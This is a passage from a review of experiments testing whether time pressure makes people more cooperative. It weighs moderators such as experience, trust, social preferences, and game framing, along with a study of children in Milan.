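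This is the best evidence against hidden opposite effects, because it counts every test instead of only the successful ones. But the experiment was about giving, and the social heuristics hypothesis makes its clearest prediction about cooperation. The experiment was also too small to detect modest differences. If gifts have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, a difference between two halves of the sample had to be at least about 7.5 points to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. The experiment would usually have missed the effect of a deadline that raised giving by 2 points in one half and lowered it by 2 in the other.

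### Experience, understanding and trust

Rand's team proposed that experience with one-shot games weakens the cooperative habit. Experienced people may differ from newcomers in many other ways, so Kvarven, Strømland and Torsvik randomly varied participants' experience. They found no evidence that experience changed the effect of time pressure. But the experience an experiment can provide may be slight compared with that of regular Mechanical Turk workers.

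The stronger objection is that inexperienced people don't show the effect either. Time pressure did not raise contributions among newcomers in the 21-laboratory replication, or in the experiments by Isler and colleagues, where about nine in ten participants said they had no experience or knowledge of public goods games. *Estimating Heterogeneity in Intuitive Prosociality* cites some evidence on the other side, a 2018 article by McAuliffe and colleagues called *Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation*. But even if experience weakens the habit of cooperating, it can't explain why newcomers don't cooperate more under time pressure.

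The effect of time pressure may also depend on whether people understand the game, since only those who know that contributing costs them money have a selfish reason to stop after reflection. Strømland, Tjøtta and Torsvik (2016), in *Cooperating, Fast and Slow*, found no overall effect of time pressure and proposed understanding of the payoffs as a moderator. In the 21-laboratory replication, however, time pressure did not raise contributions even among people who understood the payoffs. Strømland and Torsvik later worked on the Norwegian study that attributed such moderator effects to chance.

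Trust also matters in the social heuristics hypothesis, because people who can't rely on those around them should not acquire a habit of cooperating. Margoni, Nava and colleagues (2026), in *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood*, cite earlier work by Rand and Kraft-Todd and by Capraro and Cococcioni as evidence that intuition favours cooperation most in high-trust environments. But in the experiments in *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis*, trusting people cooperated more in general, and time pressure did not increase their cooperation. That was a weak test, because in one of the experiments only about a quarter of the hurried participants answered in time.

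Data from Isler and colleagues suggest why trust might matter a great deal for cooperation but very little for the effect of time pressure. People who expected others to give more gave more themselves, with a correlation of 0.65. But time limits did not change these expectations, even though participants had to state them under the same limits as their contributions. If a deadline doesn't change how much people trust others, it can't change their contributions through trust.

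### Generous people and selfish people

Psychologists measure social value orientation by asking people to choose between ways of dividing money with someone else. They call people "prosocial" if they care about the other person's share or about equality, and "proself" if they mainly want more for themselves. If prosocial people's intuition is to give and proself people's intuition is to keep, a deadline could make prosocial people give more and proself people give less.

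Most of the evidence concerns how long people take to decide at their own pace. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues summarise two such studies. In *Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs*, Mischkowski and Glöckner (2016) found that prosocial people who took longer cooperated less. Yamagishi and colleagues (2017) found opposite relationships between speed and choice in prosocials and proselfs.

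These findings don't show that a deadline would widen the gap in generosity between the groups, because people decide slowly when they are torn. Slower prosocial people will therefore tend to be less generous, and slower proself people more generous, even if extra time changes nobody's mind.

Random assignment avoids this problem. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2020) paid people to keep to time limits in public goods games. According to D'Ecclesiis and colleagues, the experiment showed no average effect of time pressure, but gave suggestive evidence that the effect varied with people's social preferences and with their attitudes to uncertainty about what other players would do. *Intuition, reflection, and prosociality* (Grehl and Tutić, 2022) reports a field experiment in which intuition favoured prosocial behaviour more among people with stronger prosocial attitudes. Chen and Krajbich also found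 that time pressure strengthened people's existing leanings in choices about dividing money, though Teoh's team did not find this among generous people.

These results make social preferences the most plausible of the proposed moderators, because they come from several teams and mostly agree. But they are not strong enough to explain the near-zero average in the cooperation experiments. A convincing test would measure preferences in a separate session, fix the prediction in advance, and recruit several thousand people. A positive result would mean that haste makes people act more on their existing social preferences, which differs from the 2012 claim that people in general are cooperative before they think.

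D'Ecclesiis and colleagues examined a related trait, the habit of taking other people's point of view. They had 652 people at a university laboratory in Venice choose one of three ways to divide 96 points among four players. The most selfish option gave the chooser 30 points and the poorest player 6, while the most generous gave the chooser 24 and the poorest player 12. Because the total was always 96, nobody could justify a choice on the grounds that it made the group richer. Giving up 6 points cost the chooser only €0.18.

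The team scored the choices from 1 for the most selfish to 3 for the most generous. Among people who scored high on a questionnaire about taking others' perspectives, each extra 10 seconds of decision time was associated with a choice score about 0.04 lower. Among low scorers, it was associated with a choice score about 0.04 higher, but this was not statistically significant. One interpretation is that people who habitually consider others see at once how a selfish choice would affect other people, and notice only later what they themselves would give up by being generous. People without the habit would notice the two in the opposite order.

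But the study is correlational, because nobody assigned participants to decide fast or slowly. Participants had also seen the options in the instructions and answered questions about them before the clock started, so the recorded time left out much of their thinking. The software recorded usable times for only 525 of the 652 participants, and the preregistered plan did not include decision time. Empathic concern, a measure of sympathy from the same questionnaire, showed the reverse pattern: slower choices were relatively more generous among more sympathetic people. The theory about considering others early did not predict that contrast, so both results need to be tested in an experiment that assigns time limits at random.

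### Building up a common good or taking from one

Deciding fast could also have opposite effects in different situations. Isler and colleagues expected the standard game, in which people put money into a common pot, to trigger cooperative habits, and a game in which they could take money out of a full pot to trigger a selfish impulse.

In the taking game, where the pot starts full, people with a five-second deadline left about 6 points less in it than people who had to wait (p = 0.009). In the standard game, the two groups gave almost the same amount. Under time pressure, people therefore cooperated 7.2 points more in the standard game than in the taking game, compared with 1.3 points more after a delay. The drop in the taking game was about as large among people who understood the payoffs (5.1 points) as among those who didn't (5.9 points), so misunderstanding doesn't explain it.

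The evidence that the deadline had a different effect in the two games is thin (p = 0.046). The team's other experiment, with a 10-second deadline, showed no such difference (p = 0.825). When the two experiments are weighted by their precision, the deadline's effects in the two games differ by roughly 3 points, with a margin of error of about 4. Isler and colleagues could fairly reply that only the shorter deadline was strict enough to stop people from thinking. Only 59 percent of the hurried participants met that deadline, but the rest typically took just 6.4 seconds, and the researchers kept them in the analysis.

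Time pressure lowered cooperation in one game and left average cooperation unchanged in the other, so even if the result is right, it isn't a case of opposite effects. Almost all the experiments on cooperation have used games in which people give money, so a selfish impulse to take can't explain why their average effect is near zero.

Isler and colleagues also suggest that a cooperative habit and a selfish impulse may cancel out within the same person. This is possible, but an experiment that measures only contributions can't distinguish two balanced intuitions from none. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change the situation in a way that weakens only one intuition, and then show that the deadline moves contributions in the predicted direction.

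*The Games We Play* (Teoh and Hutcherson, 2022) reported a seemingly similar result. In its two preregistered experiments, with 304 people, the direction of the effect of time pressure depended on whether the partner could veto the division. But the researchers attributed the difference to what hurried people looked at, and the reversal did not reappear in their team's later experiment.

### Young children

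The largest recent effect of time pressure comes from Margoni and colleagues' study of 537 children aged 3 to 10 at kindergartens and primary schools in Milan. The researchers randomly assigned half of the children to answer within 10 seconds and the other half to wait at least 10 seconds. An experimenter tested each child individually, and about 95 percent of the hurried answers came in time. The researchers kept the late answers in the analysis, so the kind of selection that distorted the adult experiments can't explain the results.

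The children played for candies with partners who did not exist. In the public goods game, they could put none, two or all four of their candies into a shared bowl, where the experimenter doubled them. In other games, they could give candies to another child, accept or reject another child's division of four candies, and lie about which colour group they belonged to. Lying earned the child three candies and left the partner with one, while telling the truth reversed these amounts. The children also judged two moral dilemmas.

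The researchers calculated a prosociality score for each child from the pattern of answers across the tasks. At age 3, hurried children scored higher than children who had to wait, by 0.66, or roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation (95 percent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.97). The gap narrowed by about 0.11 for each year of age, so the two groups' fitted scores were equal at about age 9. It narrowed mainly because scores rose with age among children who had to wait, while hurried children's scores did not change reliably. Among those aged 9 and 10, the difference was −0.17 (interval −0.43 to 0.08), so time pressure may have had no effect at that age or may have moderately reduced prosociality.

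The effect at age 3 varied across tasks. It was largest for honesty, where hurried children were about 41 percentage points less likely to lie. The effect in the public goods game was borderline, with an interval that just included zero, and there was no reliable effect on giving candies away. Children also scored as more prosocial if they accepted an unfair division, which benefits the partner but usually earns the child a candy too.

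Three-year-olds may struggle with the rules of five games, and a deadline could make that worse. Margoni and colleagues explained the rules without time pressure and excluded the few children who repeatedly failed questions about them. In most tasks, the deadline did not shift the youngest children's choices in the direction that random answering would. The pattern also held without the children under 5. However, the researchers did not preregister the study or include a group without a time limit. Ten seconds is a long time for a small child to wait in front of four candies, so the wait may have made the youngest more selfish without the deadline making anyone more generous.

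Supporters of the social heuristics hypothesis can point out that the youngest children were more prosocial when they had less time to think, and suppose that they had learned to be prosocial at home. But according to the theory, deliberation helps people see that cooperating with a stranger isn't in their interest. Older children should be better at working this out, so we might expect the effect to grow with age, but it disappeared. Supporters could answer that older children have also learned moral rules, which they apply when they reflect. Nativists, who think that people are born with prosocial tendencies, can explain the early effect equally well. Margoni and colleagues meant to test the two theories against each other but concluded during revision that their design could not do it.

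The study doesn't settle whether haste makes adults slightly more cooperative. The effect had disappeared by the oldest ages tested, but it could change again after age 10. Margoni and colleagues cite earlier work by members of their team in which adolescents contributed less to a common pot under time pressure. If both findings hold up, the effect of time pressure changes direction between early childhood and adolescence. Such a reversal would be a case of opposite effects in different people, but it would not explain an average near zero in experiments on adults.
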